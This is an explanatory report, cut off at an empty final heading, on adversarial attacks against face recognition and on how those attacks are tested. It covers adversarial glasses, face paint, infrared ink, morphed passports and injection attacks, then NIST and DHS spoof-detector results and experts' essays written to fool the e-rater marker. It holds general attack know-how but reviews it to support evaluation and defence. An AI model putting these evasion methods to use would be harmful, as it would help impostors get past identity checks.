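| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97% | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | First author | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
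| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Evasion worked for everyone, but the first author needed larger frames against the smaller network. When he wore the ordinary-sized frames, the network recognised him in every picture. He was the only person who wore glasses in its training pictures, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. With the threshold applied, two of the six attempts worked in every picture, two worked in about half to three quarters, and two never worked. These results are striking for a printed strip of paper, but six attempts is a small sample. Each attempt was tested on dozens of pictures of one person in one room, so we can't learn much from them about other people. The networks also had to choose a name from a short list, whereas a passport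 gate compares one face with one photograph.

The researchers also attacked a commercial service, Face++, without access to its internals. They gave it the training pictures of the same ten people, and it built a recogniser that returned the three most likely names with confidence scores. They tested 25 pairs of glasses at a time and adjusted the designs towards those that made the recogniser rank the target higher. If the target was not among the three names, they first tried to impersonate somebody who was. The attack succeeded for all four pairings of attacker and target in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries.

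However, these glasses existed only in digital pictures. The recogniser may also have been easy to fool. One pairing took an average of 25 queries, which is exactly one batch, so the random glasses that started the search were apparently good enough. Randomly coloured glasses also evaded recognition immediately in several pictures. The test does show that Face++'s limit at the time, 50,000 free queries a month, was no obstacle.

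### What the follow-up added

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) replaced the smoothness penalty with a neural network trained on pictures of real glasses. This network generates frames that resemble real designs and fool the face recogniser. Three authors again wore the frames, this time against four recognition networks, two of them built on a different design called OpenFace. The wearers moved their heads up, down, sideways and in a circle.

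The researchers repeated the 2016 method under the same conditions. Average evasion was 97% with the new method and 67% with the old one. Almost all of that difference comes from one of the three wearers, the first author. The old method worked in about 9% of his video frames, compared with about 95% for the other two wearers. The new method raised his figure to about 95%.

The gain in impersonation, from 31% to about 70%, was spread more widely. But when a pattern failed, usually because its colours were too extreme to print, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get 12 results, so an attacker who needs to pass as one particular person should expect to do worse than 70%. In four of the 12 results, no frame reached the confidence threshold.

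The follow-up also tested lighting, using a lamp with a dimmer to vary the brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. The search included a model of how each printed colour changes with brightness. Without that model, the first author's evasion rate fell from 88% to 40%. With it, the average across all three wearers was 96%.

In digital pictures, more than 90% of new people could find a pattern that hid them in a set of ten, so the glasses need not be custom-made. Glasses made for one network design worked less well on the other. Of the video frames that fooled the first design, between 20% and 52% also fooled the other.

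In an online study, 301 people judged whether eyeglass patterns were real or computer-generated. They called real designs real 61% of the time, compared with 45% for the new printed patterns and 34% for the 2016 ones. They saw flat drawings of frames, so the study did not test whether a guard would notice the glasses on a face.

### Hats, masks, make-up and light

Other researchers have put the pattern on different objects. Kaznacheev and colleagues list a sticker for a hat and a fabric face mask that lowers ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554, enough to turn most matches into rejections. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an impersonation attack that uses lipstick, but each user has to run the whole computation again. They also describe a printed 3D surface that fits over the face and a projector that casts a pattern onto the face. The surface can get past some spoof detectors,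 which are programs that check for a real, live face in front of the camera, but it needs special printing and a precise fit. The projector needs controlled lighting.

Infrared light is useful for these attacks because cameras pick it up and people can't see it. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used a small hidden device to shine it on the wearer's face. The reported success rate of over 70% is for finding a pattern the device could produce, not for getting past a camera. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) later built glasses with infrared lasers because they thought earlier attacks often looked suspicious, coped badly with changes in the surroundings or had limited success in practice.

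### The report of nineteen unlocked phones

The best-known claim that patterned glasses can fool real products comes from the Chinese company RealAI. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that the company computed a pattern for the eye region from a photograph of the phone's owner, printed it and stuck it on a pair of glasses. Within 15 minutes, the team unlocked all 19 Android models it tested, but it failed to unlock the only other phone, an iPhone 11. RealAI also said that it had passed the face checks of some government and financial apps and had opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

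The news coverage reports only what RealAI said. The company does not appear to have published a paper or a test protocol, so outsiders can't check how many people wore the glasses, how many attempts each phone took or what counted as a success. It is also unclear whether the computation was necessary, since a printed photo of the owner's eyes stuck on the frame might have unlocked the phones just as readily. The result is plausible, especially for phones that rely on a single ordinary camera, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

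A trick that needed no computed pattern had already worked on an iPhone. MacRumors' *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone* (2019) describes how Tencent researchers fitted the phone's owner, who was playing an unconscious victim, with glasses that had tape on them. The face was already the right one, so the glasses and tape only had to defeat the check that the owner was alert.

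### Five tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to overcome the weaknesses of printed glasses. Kaznacheev and colleagues printed their grey forehead pattern and filmed people wearing it as they walked towards a camera. Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched for stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on a face by hand in five to ten minutes.

*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that use near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark. The attacker wears four patches of transparent ink on the skin. The ink absorbs infrared light, so the patches look dark to the camera but are invisible to people. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) avoids printing by showing the pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth.

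*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) uses a nineteenth-century theatrical illusion called Pepper's ghost. A sheet of glass stands at an angle between the camera and the attacker and reflects another person's face from a tablet lying flat on the table. The camera records a blend of the two faces. The attack is mainly meant for impersonation. Xie and colleagues tested both impersonation and evasion, and the other three studies tested only evasion.

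| Study | People | Systems | Deployed product | Attack succeeded | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | 2 open-source matchers | None | 63–72% of frames on ArcFace, 92–99% on FaceNet | None worn |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | 10 research models | None measured | 20% of comparisons | 5% with a random painted pattern |
| Xie and colleagues | Not stated | 4 research models | None | 82% of frames | 46% with randomly placed ink |
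| Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | A security camera, Face++ and one open model | The camera and Face++ | 48–56% of trials on the camera | 24–28% with earlier patterns |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | 0 | 5 open-source matchers, 3 spoof detectors | None | 0–9% of frames matched the chosen person | None |

The face-paint study shows most clearly how much weaker an attack can be on real faces than in simulation. The researchers first used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs, and the best pattern cut the models' average accuracy to 26%. When they painted the same pattern on 20 real faces, accuracy was 80%. Any paint would have caused part of the remaining effect, since a random pattern reduced accuracy from 99.5% to 95%. Results also varied widely between models, with one version of FaceNet failing on about half the comparisons and several newer models failing on fewer than one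 in ten.

Several participants said that Face ID on their phones stopped recognising them when they wore the paint. This is the study's only evidence about a product, and it includes no count of these reports. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use strict thresholds, which would make this kind of failure more likely.

The infrared study shows why the simulation has to match the physics. When Xie and colleagues treated the ink as black in their simulation, the patches worked in about 45% of frames, no better than ink in random places. Once they modelled how skin reflects infrared light, the figure rose to 82%. But they describe a single 35-second video, so it is unclear how far this holds for other faces. One of the four models was also wrong in 91% of frames with random ink, so the search had little room to improve on random placement.

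The ArcFace figures are better evidence of the forehead pattern's effect than the extreme-looking FaceNet figures, because simple coverings had hardly affected ArcFace. A print of someone else's forehead had already defeated FaceNet in most of the digital tests, and nobody wore such a print in front of the camera for comparison. The paper also reports results in outdoor daylight, although its limitations section describes the tests as indoor only.

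Only Leonenkova and colleagues measured a success rate on a commercial camera. They computed the patterns on three open-source matchers without querying the camera beforehand, so this was a transfer attack. They tested each method in 125 trials. They note that a blank screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising people, but give no figures. For Face++ they report only a modest drop in average similarity, which doesn't show how often the service would have rejected the user.

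The ghost illusion is weak as an impersonation attack. In the headline result, ArcFace matched 33% of frames to someone other than the genuine person, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in twenty. In most of those frames, the match was to a third person who had no part in the attack. At that threshold, an ordinary stranger compared with a hundred people would match about five of them by chance.

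In that study, Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed 100 faces on a laptop screen rather than living people, and they argue that using real people would not have changed their conclusions. That is hard to accept in the case of the spoof detectors. They accepted most of the attack frames as genuine, but they also accepted most of the frames without an attack, even though those also showed faces on a screen. The results therefore don't show whether the illusion would get past a detector that works.

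### When a photograph would do

Together these studies provide good evidence that a worn or displayed pattern can stop a matcher from recognising someone. There is much less evidence that an attacker can impersonate a chosen person in front of a camera, and it comes mainly from tests in which a few researchers wore glasses to fool networks they had trained themselves. Most of the systems tested are open-source models whose design the attacker knows. *FACESEC*, a 2021 comparison of five face recognition systems, found that knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data, but someone attacking a commercial product often doesn't know either.

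Even a pattern that reliably evades recognition is no use at a phone or a passport gate, where the attacker wants to be let in. It could help someone avoid surveillance, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They see their paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. The case for patterned glasses is stronger, because the wearer can blame any recognition failure on the software.

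Showing the camera a picture of the victim is a simpler way to impersonate someone than wearing a computed pattern. Sharif and colleagues note that earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with photographs from social networks and with 3D-printed masks. Guards would notice either one, but nobody is watching a thief alone with a stolen phone. He would need a computed pattern only if the phone rejected the photograph as a fake but accepted a live face wearing patterned glasses. That may happen less often than tests on a matcher alone imply. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) points out that spoof detectors also catch a substantial number of adversarial inputs, so an attacker may have to fool the matcher and the detector with the same object.

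## How face systems are tested against deception

An attacker can hold a picture of the victim up to the camera, blend it into a passport photograph, or send it straight to the software as a video file. Public bodies have spent years testing defences against photographs, masks and blended passport pictures, so there is much better evidence on these attacks than on patterned glasses.

### Photographs, masks and replayed video

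A presentation attack shows the camera something false. The cheapest kind uses a printed photograph or a picture on a tablet. A replay attack plays a recorded video of the victim. A flexible silicone mask that covers the whole head costs more, but it has depth and moves with the wearer.

Face-matching software alone would accept a photograph of the person being impersonated, so remote identity checks add a spoof detector. A passive detector examines only the picture or video it receives, while an active one prompts the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, on the assumption that a fake face cannot do so.

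In July 2025, people in the UK used a video game to get past an active check. New age-check rules had just taken effect, and the chat service Discord asked users to take a video selfie while following instructions such as closing the mouth. GamesRadar+'s *UK's controversial online safety law requires Discord users to scan their face* describes how users pointed their phones at *Death Stranding 2*, which lets players pose the main character and change his expression. The magazine PC Gamer tried the trick and confirmed that it worked. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* reports that users shared their successes on Reddit.

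These reports give no success rate, and an age check is easier to fool than a bank login because any adult face will do. But the reports show that asking users to move does little to prove they are real if an attacker has a fake face that moves on command.

### One passport for two people

A morph is a single photograph blended from the faces of two or more people. If one of them applies for a passport with it, the authority may issue a genuine document that more than one of them can use. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a border officer will see a resemblance to each traveller and probably let them through, and that a face matcher will tend to accept them too. Morphs work best when the people are of the same sex and of similar age and race. Phone apps can make morphs, and printing and rescanning the result can remove traces of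 the blending.

An idealised calculation suggests why matchers accept morphs. Suppose that two strangers have embeddings *x* and *y* of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that their similarity score is 0. A picture with an embedding exactly halfway between them would score the same against both:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot (x+y)}{\|x\|\,\|x+y\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

That is well above the thresholds of 0.35 and 0.5 that the systems described earlier use. A real morph blends pictures, not embeddings, so its scores will differ. But the calculation suggests that a matcher can tell strangers apart very well and still accept a morph of them.

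NIST's results fit this explanation. *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a 2026 trade-press report from Biometric Update, covers a talk by NIST's Mei Ngan on five leading developers. Over seven years, their matchers' miss rates on ordinary photographs fell markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs declined little, if at all.

Nobody knows how common morphed passports are. According to Ngan and Grother, the known cases were found through traditional border and immigration work, which would presumably miss the best morphs.

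### False video behind the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker runs a program that imitates a camera and passes a prepared picture or video to the identity-checking software, instead of showing something false to a real camera. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) warn in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* that it is hard to tell such a virtual camera from the real one on a personal device. Unlike the owner of a passport gate, a bank whose customers use their own phones does not control the camera.

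A detector that looks for signs of paper or a screen will not find any in an injected file. Injection also gives the attacker control over every pixel again, so an attack that printing and poor lighting would have ruined may remain fully effective.

### Measuring the errors

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the usual error rates for detecting presentation attacks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks.

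Suppose that a detector gives each picture a suspicion score and flags every picture that scores at or above a threshold *T*. With *P* attack pictures and *N* honest ones, the rates are:

$$\text{APCER}(T) = \frac{\text{attack pictures scoring below } T}{P}$$

$$\text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{\text{honest pictures scoring at or above } T}{N}$$

Raising *T* wrongly flags fewer honest users as attackers but lets more attacks through. Ngan and colleagues suggest that the operators of a passport gate, where nearly everyone is honest, would usually limit the BPCER, while a bank might limit the APCER.

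Both rates measure only the detector. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts of a given type in which the whole system accepts the attacker as the victim. If a detector lets through 20% of attempts with some mask, and the matcher accepts 30% of those, the IAPAR is 6%. With a good photograph of the victim, the matcher will accept almost everything that gets past the detector, so the IAPAR will be close to the APCER. With patterned glasses on a live face, the matcher may stop more attempts than the detector does.

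The standard calls for a separate APCER for each type of attack. Suppose a tester tries five types, 100 times each. Four never succeed and the fifth succeeds 50 times, so the overall success rate is 10%. But an attacker who discovers the fifth type will use only that one and get through half the time. Adding five more types that never work would lower the average to 5% without improving the product.

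### NIST's test of spoof detectors

In early 2023, NIST invited developers to submit passive spoof detectors for free testing. It received 82 algorithms from 45 developers and ran them on its own computers, using about 21,000 honest presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types. NIST kept the attack types secret during the test to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. Afterwards it revealed only the types that several developers could detect well.

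The table shows results for impersonation attacks in still pictures, with each detector set to flag 1% of genuine pictures. The last column gives results for one of the two detectors that the US company ID R&D entered.

| Attack | Pictures | Share missed by the best algorithm | Share missed by the ID R&D entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or tablet, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
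| The same, zoomed in to hide edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |

The ID R&D entry was the best or joint best on photographs and tablets, but it missed 42% of two other types. The average of its six miss rates is 16%, while pooling all the pictures gives about 25% because nearly half of them show type 7. A buyer could not use either figure to predict how the system would perform against any one of these attacks.

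No developer came first on every type of attack. But when Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

Every algorithm made more errors on the zoomed pictures, which left out the edge of the photograph and the attacker's hands. One from Alice Biometrics missed none of the wider pictures but was not among the ten best on the zoomed ones, where the tenth-best missed about 6%. The detectors had evidently relied in part on the hands and edges, which an attacker can easily keep out of view.

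The true miss rate for silicone masks may be higher than the zero NIST measured. NIST gives a margin of error of plus or minus zero, but it calculated that margin by resampling the same pictures, and resampling can't produce a miss if the original results had none. By a common rule of thumb, zero misses in 207 independent trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The uncertainty is greater if the pictures show only a few different masks.

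To catch 99% of type 4 attacks, which were among the harder ones, even the best algorithm had to reject 20% of honest pictures. Evasion was even harder to detect. At the 1% setting, every algorithm that could check for evasion missed at least 62% of type 4 attacks.

Several algorithms did better with video than with a single still. But the comparison used only 79 impersonation videos, and one strong algorithm, from Kakao Brain, missed 4% of the videos but 1% of the matching stills. The programme did not cover active checks, special hardware such as infrared sensors, or injection attacks.

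### NIST's test of morph detectors

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) describes three tiers of difficulty: crude morphs from tools that anyone can use, morphs from automated academic methods, and high-quality morphs from commercial-grade software. Some of the methods are public, and NIST keeps others secret.

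A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the suspicious photograph alone, which is usually all a passport office has. A differential detector compares that photograph with one known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border, to check whether the two faces really match.

Single-image detectors are much better at catching morphs made with software represented in their training data. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best could catch up to 100% of these morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, but that the detection rate could fall well below 40% for morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% across all the software tested. Ngan and Grother attribute this consistency to the detectors' use of face-recognition technology, which compares identities and so relies less on the traces left by any one program.

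The newer results in Ngan's 2026 talk were similar. One of the leading differential detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one in every hundred genuine photographs. Biometric Update reports that she thought the best systems were very close to being useful and suggested running them in the background at first, so that staff could investigate flagged cases afterwards.

A passport office would need to plan for false alarms. If one in a batch of 10,000 photographs was a morph, a detector with these error rates would flag about 100 genuine photographs and have a 72% chance of catching the morph. More than 99% of its alarms would be false. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the programme's ongoing results page, now compares detectors at a stricter setting, where they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs.

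Ngan and Grother advise an office to choose a threshold that produces no more alarms than its staff can investigate. At a passport gate, a morph detector adds its own false rejections to the matcher's. They suggest that an operator could compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict, but this would let more ordinary impostors through. NIST considers it better for officials to take the photographs themselves, so that applicants cannot submit a morph.

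### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) divides biometric testing into technology, scenario and operational tests. NIST's work with stored pictures is a technology test. It is easy to repeat exactly, but it doesn't involve people holding a phone or following instructions. In a scenario test, volunteers use complete systems under realistic conditions. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs this kind of test at its facility in Maryland.

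DHS first ran a demonstration with 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the results for six active and 15 passive spoof detectors. Two of each kind stopped every attack. On printouts and screens, the median error rate was 2%, but one system's was 88%.

Honest users had more trouble with the active systems. The median active system accepted them 85% of the time and the worst only 41%, while the median passive system made no errors with them. The active systems failed 20% of people aged 46 or over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. Results also varied significantly with the phone used, which a test on stored pictures from one fixed camera could not have shown.

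The next round was a competition called the Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of its 12 passive detectors kept errors on honest users within DHS's limits, but only one met the limit for missed attacks. That detector, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users. An active system from Idemia Public Security also met the limits, missing 3.3% of attacks and flagging 4.8% of honest users. It took 23 seconds per check, compared with 2.3 seconds of processing for Paravision's.

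Passive detectors look worse in these results than in the demonstration, but the figures don't establish a trend because the entrants were different and the attacks may have been harder.

DHS also tested how well systems match a selfie to an identity document. In the demonstration, impostors from the same demographic group as the victim succeeded ten times as often as random ones. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in the rally, such impostors raised the median system's false match rate by a factor of 11. Only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptable. An impostor can gain a large advantage by choosing a victim from their own demographic group, without any disguise or technical skill.

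### Injection standards and a private assessment

Testing for injection attacks is much less mature. The European standards body CEN approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), known as CEN/TS 18099, for provisional use in October 2024. The 2026 edition also requires laboratories to test whether the product accepts legitimate users, according to the listing from Sweden's standards institute, SIS (*Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2026). The specification excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers, so a product that passes one of these tests may still be vulnerable to the other kind of attack.

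The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, should follow in 2027. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts are still discussing a list of injection methods that every test would have to include. Until they agree, products could pass tests of very different difficulty.

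Some companies commission private assessments instead. Advai, a British firm that tests AI systems, describes one in *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, a case study on the UK government's website. Advai tested a face verification system with false and manipulated images, and with attacks on the features that the system computes from a face. It also looked for features that influenced the system too much.

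Testing revealed biases in the system involving beards, glasses and features associated with sex. Advai recommended more varied training data and gave the system a comparative rating that buyers without technical knowledge could use. This is a good example of adversarial testing that identifies weaknesses the developer can correct, such as an undue influence of glasses, as well as counting failures.

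The case study does not name the system or give any error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the biases were or whether the new training data reduced them. Advai cautions that its attacks may not cover every real situation and that the system may need continual re-evaluation.

### Audits that named the vendors

The best evidence for naming vendors when publishing results comes from audits of ordinary accuracy. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from matching two faces. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported errors separately by sex and skin type.

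Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions.

| Vendor | Everyone, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

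Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, but its rate was 20.8% for one group and zero for another. The follow-up also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, higher than those of all three companies that had already faced public criticism.

This suggests that naming the vendors pushed them to improve, although it wasn't a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, and the other three vendors might have improved anyway or tuned their new versions to a test set they now knew about.

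NIST's 2019 demographic study, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, extended separate reporting by demographic group to face matching. It covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With good-quality photographs, they were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

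The differences therefore depend on how developers build and train an algorithm, so a buyer needs separate figures for each product. They also affect security, because a high false match rate within a group makes it easier for similar-looking people to impersonate its members.

NIST's spoof-detection test included a smaller check of the same kind. Ngan and colleagues set each detector to flag 3% of genuine pictures of white men, then measured what share it flagged in other groups. Results varied by detector, but no group was consistently flagged more often than the others.

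### Lessons from the record

Independent testing is useful to buyers because developers have little reason to advertise poor results. DHS chose entrants for its demonstration that broadly represented the state of the art, but one of them had an error rate of 88% on printouts and screens. DHS doesn't name the companies in its published results, so mainly the successful ones identify themselves. NIST's spoof-detection test is more useful to a buyer because it named every developer and published the full results.

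The fall from 100% to below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software shows how misleading a test can be if developers have trained on the same material, so testers should keep the items secret. NIST also allowed each developer only two entries in its spoof-detection test, which limited how much they could learn about the hidden pictures by trial and error. But secrecy prevents buyers from knowing whether an undisclosed attack is one their customers are likely to face. An exam board that kept its test answers secret would have the same trade-off.

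ID R&D's results show how much a good detector's performance can vary, so results for each type of attack should be reported separately. But separate figures are useful only if they are complete. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, Aware says that its active detector blocked every attack in DHS's classes A and B, and that its passive detector blocked every attack in class C. Neither statement covers all three classes, and an attacker can choose which class of attack to use.

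Tests should report errors on honest users alongside missed attacks, because a detector that rejected everybody would never miss an attack. One unnamed active system in the rally stopped every attack but wrongly flagged about 6% of honest users, one percentage point over the limit. That trade-off might suit a bank but not an airport. Tests also need to break errors down by group, since an average across all ages would have hidden how often the active systems failed older people.

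Tests need to be repeated because attack methods change, and a good result can go out of date even if the product stays the same. NIST recently added morphs from two methods based on diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, and it publishes fresh results as developers submit new detectors. Repeating a test also shows whether a known fault has been fixed. After the first *Gender Shades* audit, IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up found that its new version still misclassified about one in six of them.

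## Feature-based essay markers and the essays written to fool them

Some of the best early evidence on how to deceive an essay marker comes from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL and built a marker called e-rater. ETS asked writing experts to try to fool e-rater well before 2008, when it began using the software alongside human readers on GRE essays.

### From an essay to a weighted sum

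E-rater belongs to the oldest kind of marker, a regression on features that developers chose by hand. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes 11 features. Those for grammar, usage, mechanics and style cover more than 30 types of error, such as misspellings and verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Others cover organisation, development, vocabulary and the correct use of prepositions. Two compare the essay's words with those in high- and low-scoring essays on the same question.

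For the GRE, ETS leaves out the last two features so that one formula can mark answers to any question. This hardly affects agreement with human readers. On "issue" essays, in which candidates argue for a position, the general formula's scores correlated at 0.79 with a human reader's, compared with 0.74 between two readers. On "argument" essays, in which candidates assess somebody else's reasoning, the figures were 0.76 and 0.79. The formula's scores can agree this well with readers' without any check on whether an essay answers the question, presumably because people who write well usually answer it too.

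Every feature stands in for something harder to measure. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains that e-rater scores vocabulary by how rare and how long the words are, and organisation and development by the number and average length of the essay's parts. He compares this to judging how well read people are by the number of books on their shelves, which usually works but can fail when an interior decorator bought the books to fill the space.

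An invented formula with two features shows how an attacker could exploit this:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.006 \times \text{words} + 0.3 \times \text{average word length}$$

A 300-word essay with an average word length of 4.5 letters scores 0.5 + 1.8 + 1.35 = 3.65. If the candidate pastes the whole essay in a second time, the average word length stays the same but the word count doubles, so the score rises to 5.45 even though the essay contains nothing new.

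How much an essay marker rewards length depends partly on how its developer weights the features. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, gave all of e-rater's features equal weight. The scores were just as reliable, and their correlation with essay length was significantly lower.

### The invitation to stump e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, so they knew more than an ordinary candidate would.

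Each writer received two of the study's four GRE questions. For each question, they were asked to write one essay that would score too high and one that would score too low, and to explain why. The writers submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers also marked each essay on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6. The readers knew the study's general purpose, but not what each writer was trying to do.

Wendler and Bridgeman's collection also summarises an ETS study from the year before, in which about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote essays in the ordinary way. E-rater agreed with human readers much less often on the essays written to fool it:

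| Scores within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays written to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

On the trick essays, the correlation between the two readers was 0.82, while e-rater's correlation with each of them was only 0.42 and 0.37.

The writers were much better at raising scores than lowering them. Of the 30 essays they expected e-rater to score too high, 26 got a higher mark from it than the readers' average. Of the 24 they expected it to score too low, only 10 got a lower one.

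Some of these successes mean little. In six of the 26 inflated scores, the gap was only half a point, which can happen when the two readers differ by a point and e-rater agrees with the higher one. E-rater at that time also gave fewer very low marks than people did, so a deliberately terrible essay might have gained a little without any trick. A stricter count would include only the 20 essays that gained at least a point. Eight of them gained at least two points, including three that gained at least three.

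The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same set of paragraphs several times, or repeated a single paragraph with its first sentence reworded, a few key words changed and the other sentences reordered. According to a 2013 position statement from the US National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers. So did some that used key phrases from the question but agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse.

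Other writers gained marks with rambling or badly reasoned essays that used complex sentences full of relevant words. E-rater also marked some essays too harshly, including some with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Candidates would have no reason to copy those features, but they show that the software could also miss good writing.

Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not mark accurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS later added flags that detect this kind of repetition and send the essay to human readers without an e-rater score. The trick still worked on at least one ETS product for schools, according to FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*. A pupil in Virginia wrote eight paragraphs, the first of which repeated the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked." The system gave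 him a 4, its highest mark. This is a single case reported by a group that campaigns on testing, and the pupil's mother was a leading campaigner in the state.

### Rarer words and other simple changes

A real candidate can easily try memorising some impressive words and using them in place of ordinary ones. Bejar, Flor, Futagi and Ramineni tested this at ETS in 2014. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes how a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays got the same e-rater score as before.

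The invented formula suggests why. In a 300-word essay, 5% is 15 words. If each replacement is four letters longer, the average word length rises by 0.2 letters and the score by 0.06. The essay that scored 3.65 would now score 3.71, and both round to 4. Only an essay just below a rounding cutoff would get a higher mark.

Perelman objects that 5% is too low a limit, since it allows only ten substitutions in a 200-word essay. He has a point, because a candidate with a longer list could change many more words. The program also picked words at random, whereas a person could choose where a rare word fits. But the study shows that substituting a few long words usually did not fool e-rater.

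Also in 2014, Higgins and Heilman proposed a more general way to measure how far candidates can game a marker. They took real answers, altered them according to a particular strategy and examined how the marks changed. In its simplest form, a measure of this kind is the average rise over *N* answers:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(m(x_i') - m(x_i)\big)$$

Here *m* is the mark, *x* the original answer and *x′* the altered one. If a tester adds irrelevant academic words to ten answers, and four gain a mark while the others stay the same, *G* is 0.4. Nobody needs to mark the altered answers by hand, because irrelevant words should never raise a mark. A program can therefore test thousands of answers, whereas Powers and colleagues needed two readers for every essay.

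Higgins and Heilman applied their method to three open-source markers that had done best in a public competition on short answers. They tested whether longer answers, words copied from the question or general academic words would raise the marks. According to Cahill and colleagues, some of these simple strategies had significant effects, but the three markers differed greatly in how vulnerable they were. Higgins and Heilman also found that a marker's design and settings were not enough to predict its vulnerability, so an exam board would have to test the product it planned to use.

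### Nonsense that scored a 6

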